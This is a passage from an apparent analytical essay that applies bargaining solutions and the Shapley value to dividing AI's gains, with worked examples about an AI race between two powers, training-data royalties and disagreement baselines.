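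Strong monotonicity is attractive when nobody knows what AI will make possible. In the earlier growth example, where the first party's best payoff doubled, the second party got less under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. Under the equal-gains solution, both parties stay at 0.75. The second party loses nothing from the breakthrough, but the first party gains nothing either, and so has little reason to look for it.

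Equal gains also suit deals made in stages. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch 2012) describes an axiom of Kalai's under which the parties can settle a small problem first, treat its solution as the new disagreement point, and reach the same outcome as if they had settled everything at once. Suppose the feasible set is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a later advance moves the (1, 0) corner to (3, 0). If the parties wait for the advance, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give (1.5, 0.5). If they first agree on (0.5, 0.5) and then bargain over the rest, both solutions give (1, 0.67), so a first party that expected the advance would refuse the early deal. The equal-gains solution gives each party 0.75 either way.

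Without symmetry, similar axioms allow any rule that keeps the parties' gains in a fixed ratio, such as two to one. As with bargaining weights, the parties would have to justify the ratio on other grounds.

Strong monotonicity can require wasting gains. If the first party can gain up to 2, the second up to 1, and both can have their maximum at once, the equal-gains solution still gives (1, 1). Letting the first party keep its extra unit would violate strong monotonicity. If a new option then made (1.5, 1.5) the best equal outcome, the first party would drop from 2 to 1.5 because the feasible set had expanded.

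### The largest-total solution

The largest-total solution maximises u₁ + u₂, the sum of the parties' utilities. It is efficient and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. The disagreement point does not appear in the formula, so the rule can leave a party worse off than it would be with no deal. Kıbrıs notes that considering only the deals every party would accept fixes this.

Even the repaired rule can be harsh. In the growth example, where equal gains left both parties at 0.75, the largest total is 2, at the point (2, 0). The second party loses everything it had because the first party can now make better use of it.

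Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, derived the rule from efficiency and a linearity condition, which concerns whether parties evaluate a choice before or after they learn how uncertain events turn out. The two rules in this section are closely related. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* gives a set of axioms that only the repaired largest-total solution satisfies. One axiom requires an efficient outcome whenever all parties can get their best payoffs at once. If weak efficiency replaces that axiom, equal gains is the only other rule that satisfies the set.

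Unlike the Nash solution, the largest total can take account of population. Suppose A has 300 million people and B has 1.2 billion, each government shares its resources equally among its people, and each person's utility is the logarithm of their share. The largest total then gives A 20% and B 80%, so everyone in both countries gets the same amount. If the parties are still the two countries, the equal-gains solution gives each person in B a smaller gain in utility than each person in A, because the same gain per person raises B's total utility by four times as much as A's. Equalizing gains between people would require making people, rather than governments, the parties.

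### What the comparison involves

The tariff talks between the European Union and a candidate country, Kıbrıs's main example, show how the equal-gains and largest-total rules depend on the scale of utility. Suppose the tariff t lies between 0 and 1, the Union's utility is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get 0 if talks fail. The equal-gains solution is a tariff of ½. Doubling the Union's utilities to 2(1 − t) leaves its preferences unchanged. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions stay at ½, but the equal-gains solution rises to ⅔, which is worse for the Union. Before the doubling, total utility was 1 at every tariff, so every tariff satisfied the largest-total rule. Afterwards, the total is largest at a tariff of 0, which is the best outcome for the Union.

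So for the numbers to be meaningful, someone has to decide that a certain gain for the Union is as large as a certain gain for the candidate. They don't have to decide which of the two is better off overall, because adding a constant to either party's utilities doesn't change the outcome under either rule. The parties will predictably lobby whoever makes the comparison, since a party does well under equal gains by claiming that resources do little for it, and under the largest total by claiming that they do a great deal.

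One possible common scale is willingness to pay. Rachmilevitch points out that if each party's utility is its money plus what it would pay for its share of the good being divided, then it makes sense both to add gains and to equate them. But he also gives a moral reason to avoid the comparison, since a party arguably shouldn't get a smaller or larger share just because the other party wants the good more intensely.

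Past negotiations are little help in finding the right scale. *Consistency of data with bargaining theories* (2014) examines the case where researchers see how parties divided things but not their utilities. It shows that if the disagreement point is fixed, any record that fits one of the Nash, equal-gains and largest-total models also fits the other two, given suitable utility functions. For instance, we could not tell from a history of even splits between two states which principle they had been following.

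A shared unit of measurement doesn't settle which solution to use either. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) treats groups of people as parties bargaining over a single prediction model that has to serve them all. In data from North Dakota, knowing a worker's age could improve predictions of income about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Errors are measured in the same units for both groups, but equal reductions in error would give white workers nearly all of their possible improvement and non-white workers only about a tenth of theirs. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each group 57% of its possible improvement. Han and colleagues advise people to decide which axioms matter in their own setting, and to choose equal gains if they care more about strong monotonicity than about independence of scale.

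### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out its premises:

1. Each individual has preferences between gambles that are consistent enough to represent with utilities, as bargaining theory already assumes.
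2. A social observer, meaning a person or institution that ranks outcomes for the whole group, has preferences that are consistent in the same way.
3. The observer respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the observer, and if some people prefer one option and nobody prefers the other, the observer prefers it too.

It follows that the observer ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities,

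W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

in which every weight a is positive.

Two coin tosses show why. The first gives utilities of (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails. The second gives (1, 1) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. Each person has an expected utility of 0.5 in both, so both people are indifferent between the tosses, and the observer must be too. If the observer assigns 0 to (0, 0), a₁ to (1, 0) and a₂ to (0, 1), the first toss is worth (a₁ + a₂)/2 to the observer. The second is worth half the value of (1, 1), so that value must be a₁ + a₂. The observer therefore can't add a bonus for both people doing well or for their doing equally well.

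Egalitarians object to this. The first toss always leaves one person with nothing, while the second always treats the two alike. Someone who cares about equality could reasonably prefer the second toss even though neither person does. Mongin and Pivato trace such objections to John Rawls and Amartya Sen, and credit Peter Diamond with extending them to risky choices. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, likewise argue that welfare analysis based on Harsanyi's theorem can overlook distribution. A defender of Harsanyi's approach can answer that if inequality is bad for people, their own utilities should already reflect it. That answer works only if inequality can be bad only by affecting how people rate their own prospects.

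The theorem also does not determine the weights, which is a more practical problem. In the race between A and B, a weighted sum of logarithms is largest when each power's share of the 10,000 units equals its share of the weight. An observer who gives A 78% of the weight picks the Nash division, and one who gives A 99% leaves B with 100 units. Every division that uses all the units and gives both powers something is therefore best for some observer who satisfies Harsanyi's premises. The theorem requires an observer to use the same weights in every decision, which constrains the observer but does not help A and B choose a split. Harsanyi later proposed choosing the utility scales so that the weights come out equal, but Mongin and Pivato reply that none of his assumptions justifies this.

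Sen objects that these utilities may not measure welfare. If a woman prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500, then on her utility scale the step from $500 to $1,000 is bigger than the step from nothing to $500. This doesn't show that the second $500 would do more for her than the first, because we have observed only that she likes this gamble. Cubing the utility of every gamble would keep them in the same order but could change which step is bigger. Mongin and Pivato think critics sometimes overstate the point, since it shows only that the utilities might not measure welfare. Further axioms could link utility to welfare, and we would have to assess those axioms on their merits. For the race, the objection means that a logarithm chosen to describe how much two governments fear losing is weak evidence of how much their citizens would benefit from winning.

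The theorem also breaks down when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose A and B are each 95% sure of winning the race. Each expects a utility of 3.8 from racing, against 3.7 from an even split, so by the third premise the observer must prefer the race. But only one of them can win, so if the observer weights the two equally, the race is worth 4 in total, whoever is more likely to win, and the even split is worth 7.4. Mongin and Pivato present a general proof that, outside special cases, no observer can respect unanimity and maximise expected utility when people differ in both their values and their beliefs. The observer must either approve a race that both powers want for incompatible reasons or overrule them. Since rivals in AI are quite likely to disagree about who is ahead, this is probably the most damaging objection here.

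### Five answers to the race

If both powers put A's chance of winning at 80%, as originally assumed, the rules give the following divisions. Gains are measured in logarithmic utility.

| Solution | Units for A | Units for B | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 2.90 |
| Equal gains in resources | 5,789 | 4,211 | 0.56 | 2.82 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 7,400 | 2,600 | 0.67 | 2.61 |
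| Nash | 7,848 | 2,152 | 0.69 | 2.53 |
| Equal gains in log utility | 9,960 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the race were even, each power would get half in all five rows, so the rows differ only in how much A's better odds count.

The odds of winning don't affect the division with the largest total utility. One more unit adds less to a power's utility the more units it already has, so moving units from the power with more to the power with less raises the total until both hold the same amount. A will not always accept an equal split, because Forethought calculates that a power with more than about a 92.5% chance of winning would rather race than take half.

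Equal gains in log utility strongly favor A because of its better odds. Adding the same amount to two logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities by the same factor, which is about 6.3 here. The race was worth 1,585 guaranteed units to A and 6.3 to B, so A ends up with nearly 10,000 and B with 40. A's holding is 251 times B's, just as the race was worth 251 times as much to A. The rule is also very sensitive to small advantages, since a 60% chance of winning would give A 86% of the total.

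If we measure gains in resources instead, each power gets what the race was worth to it plus half of the surplus of 8,409 units. That gives A about 58% and B about 42%. Both of these rows are equal-gains solutions, yet A's share differs more between them than between the largest total and the Nash solution. The parties therefore have to agree on what to equalise before "equal gains" can specify a division.

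The Nash solution lies between the largest total and equal gains in log utility. Rachmilevitch proved that, for two parties, it is the only continuous rule independent of scale that always gives each party at least the smaller of what those two rules would give it. This makes it a natural compromise for parties who can't agree on whether to maximise the total or equalise the gains, or on how to compare their utilities. With three or more parties, no rule independent of scale can always give each party that minimum.

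### When the parties can pay each other

The differences between the rules mostly disappear when the parties can make side payments and all value money linearly. The equal-gains rule, measured in money, then maximises the surplus and splits it equally, as the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions did for Bill and Jack. The largest-total rule also maximises the surplus but does not determine the split, because moving a dollar from one party to another leaves the sum unchanged.

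The forum post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an extreme example. Alice and Bob must agree how to divide 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for one cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can divide only the tokens, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If they can also make payments, Bob should take all the tokens, exchange them for $1 billion, and give Alice half.

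One reader objected that this puts no value on Bob's ability to exchange tokens. If Alice could also get $10 million per token, she would still receive $500 million, so being a billion times worse than Bob at exchanging tokens doesn't affect her share. The post's author replied that Alice's exchange rate is irrelevant because any sensible plan uses only Bob's, and that the money depends equally on both of them because either can walk away. The author had imagined that Bob's ability came from luck, and said that if he had paid heavily to acquire it, he should recover his costs before they split the rest.

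The reply is right about the mathematics, but it depends on Alice's veto. Suppose each could keep 50 tokens without a deal. Bob would then already have $500 million, pooling the tokens would add about $500 million, and splitting that surplus equally would leave Bob with $750 million and Alice with $250 million. The rule also doesn't support the concession about costs. Money that Bob has already spent changes neither what he can get without a deal nor what the two can get together, so repaying it would need a separate principle. An AI developer that had spent billions on training a model would be in the same position when it bargained with the owner of data or computing power that the model needed.

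Some gains from AI fit the case of linear money. Suppose two firms would earn $4 billion and $2 billion from separate AI systems, or $10 billion together from a joint one. The surplus is $4 billion, and splitting it equally gives the firms $6 billion and $4 billion. Large firms with many shareholders can reasonably treat sums like these as linear, and four of the rules then agree without a philosophical theory of welfare.

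The split depends on how large the gains are compared with what the parties already have. Suppose one party has 10,000 units and the other 1,000, whether or not they reach a deal, and both have logarithmic utility. If they bargain over another 100 units, the Nash solution is almost exactly an even split. If they bargain over another 10,000, the richer party gets about 61%. In the race, the winner ends up with a thousand times what it has today, and gains that large are far outside the range in which a straight line approximates logarithmic utility well.

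Side payments also require that everyone can afford to pay. The post's author admits that bids reflect what people want only if they have enough money to bid. A poor country might benefit greatly from an AI system for its clinics and still be outbid by an advertising company. Maximising the surplus in dollars would give the system to the advertiser, and the country would be compensated only if it already had some claim to the system.

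Security, status and control fit even less well. If two powers each want mainly to be ahead of the other, one's gain is the other's loss and there is no surplus to split. A power that gives up control of a decisive AI system in return for annual payments has to trust whoever controls the system to keep paying, and may have nothing left to threaten them with if they stop. States sometimes trade security for money, but the price depends on whether they believe the payments will continue, and no division rule can make them believe this.

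## The Shapley value and divisions among many parties

With three or more parties, some of them can often make a deal without the others. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions depend only on what all the parties could get together and what each would get without a deal, so these smaller deals don't affect them. Suppose an AI lab, a chipmaker and the state that hosts the data centres can produce 100 together, in money that they all value linearly, and nothing separately. All three solutions give each party a third. The split would be the same if the lab and the chipmaker could produce 90 without the state, even though those two would then get more by leaving than the 66.7 they receive between them.

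### Coalitions and the core

A coalition is any group of parties, and its worth is the total its members can produce together without the other parties. Suppose the lab and the chipmaker can produce 60 without the state, the lab and the state can produce 40 without the chipmaker, and the chipmaker and the state can produce nothing without the lab.

The core is the set of divisions that give every coalition at least its worth, so that no group could do better by leaving. The lab and the chipmaker must get at least 60 between them, which leaves at most 40 for the state. The lab and the state must get at least 40, which leaves at most 60 for the chipmaker. Any division within these two limits is in the core, so the parties still have a wide range to bargain over. The range includes an equal split, a division that gives the lab everything, and one that gives the chipmaker 60, the state 40 and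 the lab nothing.

The core can also be empty. Suppose any two of three states could build an AI system worth 100, and the third would add nothing. However they divide the 100, at least one pair together gets 66.7 or less and could do better by leaving. If two states leave and take 50 each, the excluded state can offer one of them 60 to switch sides, so no division is stable unless the states can commit to it.

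### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 that always picks exactly one division. Imagine that the parties join one at a time and that each receives whatever its arrival adds to the worth of the group. The Shapley value pays each party its average over all possible orders:

| Order of joining | Lab adds | Chipmaker adds | State adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, chipmaker, state | 0 | 60 | 40 |
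| Lab, state, chipmaker | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Chipmaker, lab, state | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Chipmaker, state, lab | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| State, lab, chipmaker | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| State, chipmaker, lab | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **50** | **30** | **20** |

If there are n parties and v(S) is the worth of coalition S, the Shapley value of party i is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every coalition S that does not include i, and s is the number of parties in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S join before i. For the lab, this gives ⅓ × 0 + ⅙ × 60 + ⅙ × 40 + ⅓ × 100 = 50.

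The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the payoffs to add up to what all the parties produce together. Symmetry requires that two parties that add the same amount to every coalition get the same payoff. The null-player axiom requires that a party that never adds anything gets nothing. Additivity requires that if the parties work on two separate projects, each party's payoff for both together is the sum of its payoffs from the two.

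The proof uses the Harsanyi dividend, which *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) defines as a coalition's worth minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. In the example, the dividend of the lab and the chipmaker is 60, that of the lab and the state is 40, and that of all three is 100 − 60 − 40 = 0. We can therefore treat the whole problem as a sum of simpler ones, each with a single group that creates value only when all its members take part. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) explains that the first three axioms require an equal split within that group and nothing for anyone else. Additivity then lets us add up the results, so the lab gets half of 60 plus half of 40, or 50.

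Additivity is the least obvious of the four axioms. It lets parties settle each project separately without affecting their total payoff, but it means a party that did badly out of one project can't get extra from the next to make up for it.

With two parties, the Shapley value gives each what it could get alone plus half the surplus. This is also the Nash solution when the parties can make side payments and value money linearly. *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (2009) points out that two parties can form only one real coalition, and both rules treat its members symmetrically.

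The Shapley value is not always in the core. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* notes that it is guaranteed to be if the game is convex, meaning that a party never adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023) cites a result by Vasil'ev that if no dividend is negative, the core consists of every way of sharing each dividend among the members of its coalition. So the core in the example contains every way of dividing 60 between the lab and the chipmaker and 40 between the lab and the state. The Shapley value divides each amount equally. Someone who thought the lab deserved more, perhaps because it took the larger risk, could choose other shares without giving any party a reason to leave.

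### Pay and replaceability

Now suppose a second lab appears that can do everything the first can, and having both adds nothing. The chipmaker adds 60 unless it joins before both labs, which happens in a third of the orders, so it gets 40. The state adds 40 unless it joins before both labs, so it gets 26.7. The two labs share the remaining 33.3. The total is still 100 and a lab is still needed, but the two labs together get a third less than the single lab did because either can replace the other.

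Competition would leave the two labs with even less. The chipmaker, the state and either lab can produce 100 without the other lab, so in the core both labs get nothing, the chipmaker gets 60 and the state gets 40. The Shapley value is outside the core here, and it is doubtful as a prediction because the chipmaker and the state would be better off making the labs bid against each other. As a fairness rule it has an advantage over the core, since it gives the labs a share for filling a role the project needs, even though the project could do without either one of them.

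Replaceability does not seem to be a reason of fairness in itself. The first lab's work, costs and risks are the same as before, yet its pay has fallen from 50 to 16.7 because somebody else can do the same thing. The others would now lose less without the lab, which explains why they would offer it less but not why it deserves less. Similarly, the formula gives the host state 20 whether it spent years building power stations or merely has the legal power to refuse a permit.

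Replaceability is a better guide to fairness when scarcity results from something a party did, such as developing a skill that nobody else learned. Paying more for scarce inputs can also encourage people to supply more of them, but it also rewards keeping them scarce. The first lab would gain 33.3 if its rival disappeared, so it has an incentive of that size to buy its rival or lobby for rules that would keep it out.

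A country with no labs, chips, data or sites that anyone needs adds nothing to any coalition, so under the null-player axiom the Shapley value gives it nothing, however poor it is.

### Merging, splitting and who counts as a party

Parties can also change their pay by changing how many of them there are:

| Who the parties are | Lab or labs | Chipmaker | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 50 | 30 | 20 |
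| Two labs, either of which is enough | 33.3 | 40 | 26.7 |
| One lab split into two companies, both indispensable | 66.7 | 20 | 13.3 |

Two interchangeable labs would gain 16.7 by merging, even though the merger produces nothing new. A single lab would gain the same amount by splitting its researchers and software into separate companies, each useless without the other. Parties therefore gain by merging with their substitutes and by splitting themselves into complements.

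*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proves that no payment rule can both follow the Shapley value exactly for the parties that come forward and remove every incentive for a party to pose as several. In the proof, two data providers hold data that have value only when combined, and one of them poses as two. This raises its share from a half to two thirds, the same increase the country got by negotiating as two parties under the Nash solution. With ten false identities it would receive 10/11.

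The Banzhaf value, which averages a party's contributions over all coalitions instead of all orders, would remove this particular gain from splitting. Each of the three apparent providers would get ¼, but the remaining quarter of the value would go to nobody.

Deciding who counts as a party raises the same difficulty, even without deception. Suppose every group also needs an electricity supplier, which the others had planned to pay at the market price. If the supplier becomes a fourth party, it gets 33.3, and the lab, the chipmaker and the state each lose a third of their payoff. The same could happen with users, workers or the public, depending on whether the project could go ahead without them as a group. A union of essential workers could have a large Shapley value even if each worker was easy to replace individually. Parties would therefore fight over who counts as a party before they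 applied the formula.

### Royalties for training data

The most developed proposals for using the Shapley value in AI concern payments to people whose work was used to train it. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024), the coalitions are groups of copyright owners. A group's worth is the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on its data would generate the picture or text that the real model produced, measured relative to a model trained only on public-domain material. Each owner receives a share of the royalties proportional to its Shapley value.

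For example, suppose one owner's pictures make a given image 8 times as likely, another's make it twice as likely, and both collections together make it 32 times as likely. In base-2 logarithms, the first collection is worth 3, the second 1, and both together 5. The first owner's Shapley value is 3.5 and the second's is 1.5, so they get 70 and 30 cents of each dollar of royalties.

Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model on different combinations of work by four painters it had not seen, Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The painter whose style the target image most resembled received the largest share, and painters shared the credit when a request called for a blend of their styles. In a test with a small language model and medical abstracts, a collection of such abstracts had the highest value, Wikipedia had a small positive one, and European Parliament proceedings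 had a negative one, which the royalty formula would count as zero.

The rule worked less well when none of the owners had contributed anything relevant. For images of Coca-Cola and DHL logos, it gave Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google nearly equal shares, so each would collect roughly a quarter of the royalties for a logo it had nothing to do with. Wang and colleagues consider the near-equal split reassuring because no brand gets a disproportionate amount. But the formula divides the whole pool however little the owners' data mattered, so the null-player axiom no longer protects whoever is paying. It would be fairer to shrink the pool when the owners' total contribution is small.

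The amount of computing required is a serious obstacle. An exact calculation needs a model for every combination of owners, which means 16 models for four owners and more than a billion for thirty. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) instead samples 64 random orders and trains smaller proxy models, which would take at most 1,920 evaluations for thirty owners. Wang and colleagues suggest calculating shares for only a sample of transactions, and expect their scheme to work best with a handful of large owners. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) trains a separate model to predict Shapley values without retraining the original, but it covers only supervised learning, in which each example has a correct answer. According to the paper, it is also hard to choose a reasonable measure of worth for generative models. More computing power would not solve that problem, because the probability of generating an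 image is not the same as what a customer would pay for it.

Splitting is a practical threat here because accounts are easy to create. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when extra data bring diminishing returns of a common kind, an owner can expect to gain by dividing a dataset among shell companies. The paper proposes calculating a Shapley value for each individual piece of data and paying each owner the sum for its pieces. Regrouping the same data then leaves the total payment unchanged, and the paper proves that no other rule satisfies its axioms. This remedy would be hard to extend to the wider division of AI's gains, because chipmakers and states lack the natural small units that datasets have.

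The ordinary Shapley value doesn't stop owners from submitting copies or paraphrases of their data to earn more. Burnat and Davidson group similar items together and calculate payments for the groups. In tests on artificial data, attackers who used copies and near-copies earned 1.74 times their honest pay under the ordinary Shapley value, but 0.96 times under the grouped method. Grouping similar items wouldn't detect an owner who splits a dataset into parts with nothing in common, so a payer would also need to check who controls each account.

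Wang and colleagues say that AI developers would usually decide for themselves how much to keep, but suggest treating the developer as one more party, without which every coalition is worth nothing. The developer's share then depends on whether the datasets complement or substitute for one another. With ten data owners, the developer gets half if each dataset adds the same amount regardless of the others, 9% if all ten are indispensable, and 91% if any one of them is enough. News publishers that report the same events are closer to the last case, which helps explain why they might want to negotiate together.

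Some of them have begun to do so. The Internet Licensing Collective offers publishers payment for content used in AI search, and Yahoo became its first licensee in November 2026, as Guaglione reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (2026).

The startup Parallel (2026) has gone further and adopted the Shapley value itself. Its Index platform estimates how much each source contributed to an AI agent's task, and Parallel promises higher pay for content that is "hard to replace". Because the platform credits the sources an agent uses during a task, it doesn't need to retrain a model to value each one. Fortune (2026), a member of the scheme, contrasts it with the fixed fees that OpenAI has negotiated with large publishers. It also notes that the contributions are difficult to estimate and that publishers may not want to depend on another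 intermediary.

Google has a pilot with a similar aim. According to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*, the payments depend on how much each publisher's content contributes to AI answers. Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, reports that one early participant gets over $1 million a year, while small and midsize sites receive payments worth less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. He asks what determines the amounts and who can check them. A Shapley formula would determine the amounts, but outsiders still couldn't check them, because only the company running the system can see what the system would have produced without a given source.

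The Shapley formula does not account for what a contribution cost to make, so even an accurate calculation could pay a source too little to keep it going. *Compensation Design* (2026) distinguishes dividing revenue already earned from persuading contributors with private costs to take part. If an investigation costs a newspaper $100,000 and has a Shapley value of $60,000, the newspaper has no financial reason to do another.

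### When shares change the size of the gains

*Fine-tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models investment by two firms, one that builds a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it to a particular field. They first agree how to split the revenue, then the first firm decides how much to invest, and then the second does. Better performance brings in more revenue, but each improvement costs more than the last.

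Suppose revenue equals performance, and it costs the model's maker and the adapter each 0.005x² to improve performance by x. A firm that will get all the revenue improves performance by 100, and one that will get half improves it by 50. If the maker takes everything, revenue is 100, the maker spends 50 and total profit is 50. With an even split, revenue is still 100, but each firm spends only 12.5 and total profit is 75. If the adapter's costs were halved, a maker that could dictate the terms would earn most by keeping only two-thirds of the revenue.

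The bargaining solutions give different splits here, although both firms value money linearly, because changing the split also changes what they produce. As the adapter's costs grow extremely high, it contributes almost nothing, and the largest-total solution gives all the revenue to the maker. The maker's share is only 80% under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, 75% under the Nash solution and 67% under equal gains, because the adapter can still block the product. If the firms could also make a fixed payment at the start, they could choose the revenue split that gives the largest total profit and divide that profit equally.

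Laufer and colleagues warn that dividing revenue by contribution can lead to a worse product than other arrangements. When many adapters face the same split, some improve the model, some sell it unchanged and others stay out. One adapter's refusal no longer blocks the rest, so refusing gives it less bargaining power.

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, consider a longer chain of contributors that includes training data, base models, fine-tuning and prompts. They report that their method's allocations match human reference judgments more closely. This is some evidence that people would find the shares reasonable, but not evidence that the shares would lead contributors to invest the right amount.

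### Harsanyi's solution

The Shapley value requires each coalition's worth to be a single sum that its members can divide freely. When the gains can't be divided this way, as with influence over one AI system, each coalition instead has a set of payoff combinations its members can achieve. *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (Harsanyi, 1963) gives a solution that covers both cases.

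The Harsanyi value gives each party a weight that converts its utility to a common scale. Starting with the smallest coalitions, each coalition gives its members equal dividends on that scale, added to what they get from the smaller coalitions they belong to. The weights must also be such that the final outcome has the largest possible total utility on that scale.

For two parties, the result is the Nash solution, whose proof relied on such a scale. In the race between A and B, A's utility has about 3.65 times the weight of B's on this scale. If the parties can instead make side payments and value money linearly, all the weights are equal and the result is the Shapley value, so the Nash solution and the Shapley value are special cases of one principle.

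Shapley later proposed a different extension of his rule. Hart showed in *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution* (1985) that axioms of the same form can select either solution, depending on whether a solution specifies payoffs for every coalition or only for the whole group. Economists had found examples in which Shapley's extension gave troubling results. Hart calculated Harsanyi's solution for the same examples in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets* and found that the difficulties disappeared.

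Harsanyi's solution is the more natural choice for a negotiation over what AI systems should do, but it requires estimating what every possible coalition could achieve for its members. Ten parties can form 1,023 coalitions, most of which, by a wide margin, have never been tried.

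## What each party gets without a deal

Every rule so far, except the plain largest-total solution, starts from what the parties, alone or in coalitions, could get without a general agreement. For A and B, we assumed that they would race. Real negotiators would argue about this starting point. A could say that signing means giving up a likely victory, B could answer that nobody has won yet, and a third country might deny that either has a special claim to AI's gains.

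### Five baselines for AI

A baseline here is any situation proposed as the disagreement point. The simplest is today's holdings, 10 units for each power. A power that is behind could defend this choice, and so could anyone who thinks that a lead in an unfinished race gives no right to the prize. The leader would object that holdings will change if talks fail.

The leader would prefer to use the expected result of the race as the no-deal baseline. An arbitrator with no sympathy for the leader might use it too, because the leader won't sign a deal worth less to it than racing.

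Workers who expect AI to take their jobs could argue that the baseline should be a world without AI, since a deal would then have to make up their losses before it counted as a gain to them. Somebody would have to estimate how the economy would have grown without AI, which gets harder the longer AI is in use. Suppose that without AI, A would have had 40 units and B 10.

Populous countries and people whose writing trained the systems could argue that everyone has an equal claim to AI because it depends on knowledge that humanity built up together. If A has 300 million people and B has 1.2 billion, as in the earlier population example, A can claim 2,000 of the 10,000 units and B the other 8,000.

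The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that nobody may improve their own position by worsening someone else's, and that fair bargaining starts from what each party could have if nobody did this. Both states that fear coercion and people who see nothing wrong with winning a fair competition could defend this baseline. One way to apply it to the race is to let the winner take everything that nobody owns yet, but require it to leave the loser's original 10 units alone.

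The table applies three rules to these baselines, assuming both powers have logarithmic utility. The second and third columns give the guaranteed number of units that each power would find as good as no deal.

| Baseline | Worth to A | Worth to B | A's share: Nash | A's share: Kalai–Smorodinsky | A's share: equal gains in resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's holdings | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
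| World without AI | 40 | 10 | 55% | 54% | 50% |
| Race | 1,585 | 6.3 | 78% | 74% | 58% |
| Race that leaves the loser its 10 units | 2,510 | 40 | 78% | 75% | 62% |
| Equal claim per person | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Under the Nash solution, A's share ranges from 20% to 78% depending on the baseline. For any one baseline, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ by less than 5 percentage points, and all three rules differ by at most about 20 points. Using equal gains in log utility would widen the differences between rules, because that rule gave A nearly everything in the race.

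Gauthier's baseline, which bans harming others, helps B surprisingly little and leaves A with the advantage of being likely to win. Protecting the loser raises the value of the race to B from about 6 units to 40, but A could lose too, and the same protection raises its value to A by 925 units. A's share therefore hardly changes under the Nash solution and goes up under equal gains in resources.

Giving each person an equal claim assigns all 10,000 units before bargaining starts, so no surplus remains to divide under the three rules.

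### Stalled talks and outside options

Even when everyone agrees on what a party could get elsewhere, it isn't obvious how this should affect the deal. Suppose a publisher and an AI lab can make 100 together, the lab gets nothing without the publisher, and the publisher could get 30 by selling its archive to someone else. If we use 30 and 0 as the disagreement point and split the surplus of 70 equally, the publisher gets 30 + 35 = 65. If we treat the 30 only as a floor, the two split the 100 equally, because 50 is more than the publisher could get by leaving.

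Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, call the first method naive. They argue that an outside option, meaning what a party can get by leaving for good, should affect the deal only if the party would otherwise leave. In a game of alternating offers between equally patient players, each expects about 50. A publisher with an outside offer of 30 would lose by walking away, so the lab would have no reason to believe a threat to leave. If the outside offer were 60, the threat would be credible, but the lab would only need to match the offer. The publisher would then get 60, compared with 80 under the first method.

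The first method is right if the publisher receives the 30 while talks are stalled, perhaps from an existing licence that a deal would replace. The publisher then loses less by waiting than the lab does. The method is also right if something outside the parties' control could end the talks at any time and leave the publisher with 30. Binmore and colleagues modelled these two pressures, impatience and the risk of breakdown, in 1986. When both are present, the answer can fall in between. If the monthly chance of a breakdown equals the monthly rate at which delay shrinks the gains, and the publisher gets the 30 only after a breakdown, its disagreement payoff is 15 and its share is 57.5.

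Whether the race is an outside option or the disagreement point changes how A and B divide the gains by thousands of units. If they stop developing AI while they negotiate, each holds 10 units for as long as the talks are stalled, and racing is an outside option. With equal patience they split the 10,000 units evenly, and A accepts because it values the race at only 1,585. If both keep building during the talks, they are racing while they disagree, so the race sets the disagreement point and the Nash solution gives A 78%. In this model, a pause during negotiations would by itself lower A's share by 28 percentage points. The leader therefore has a reason to resist a pause, and the power that is behind has a reason to ask for one, whatever either thinks about safety.

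A large enough lead would still affect the bargain during a pause. If A had a 95% chance of winning the race, it would value racing at 6,310 units, and B would have to offer that much to keep A from leaving the pause.

### Which view fits behaviour

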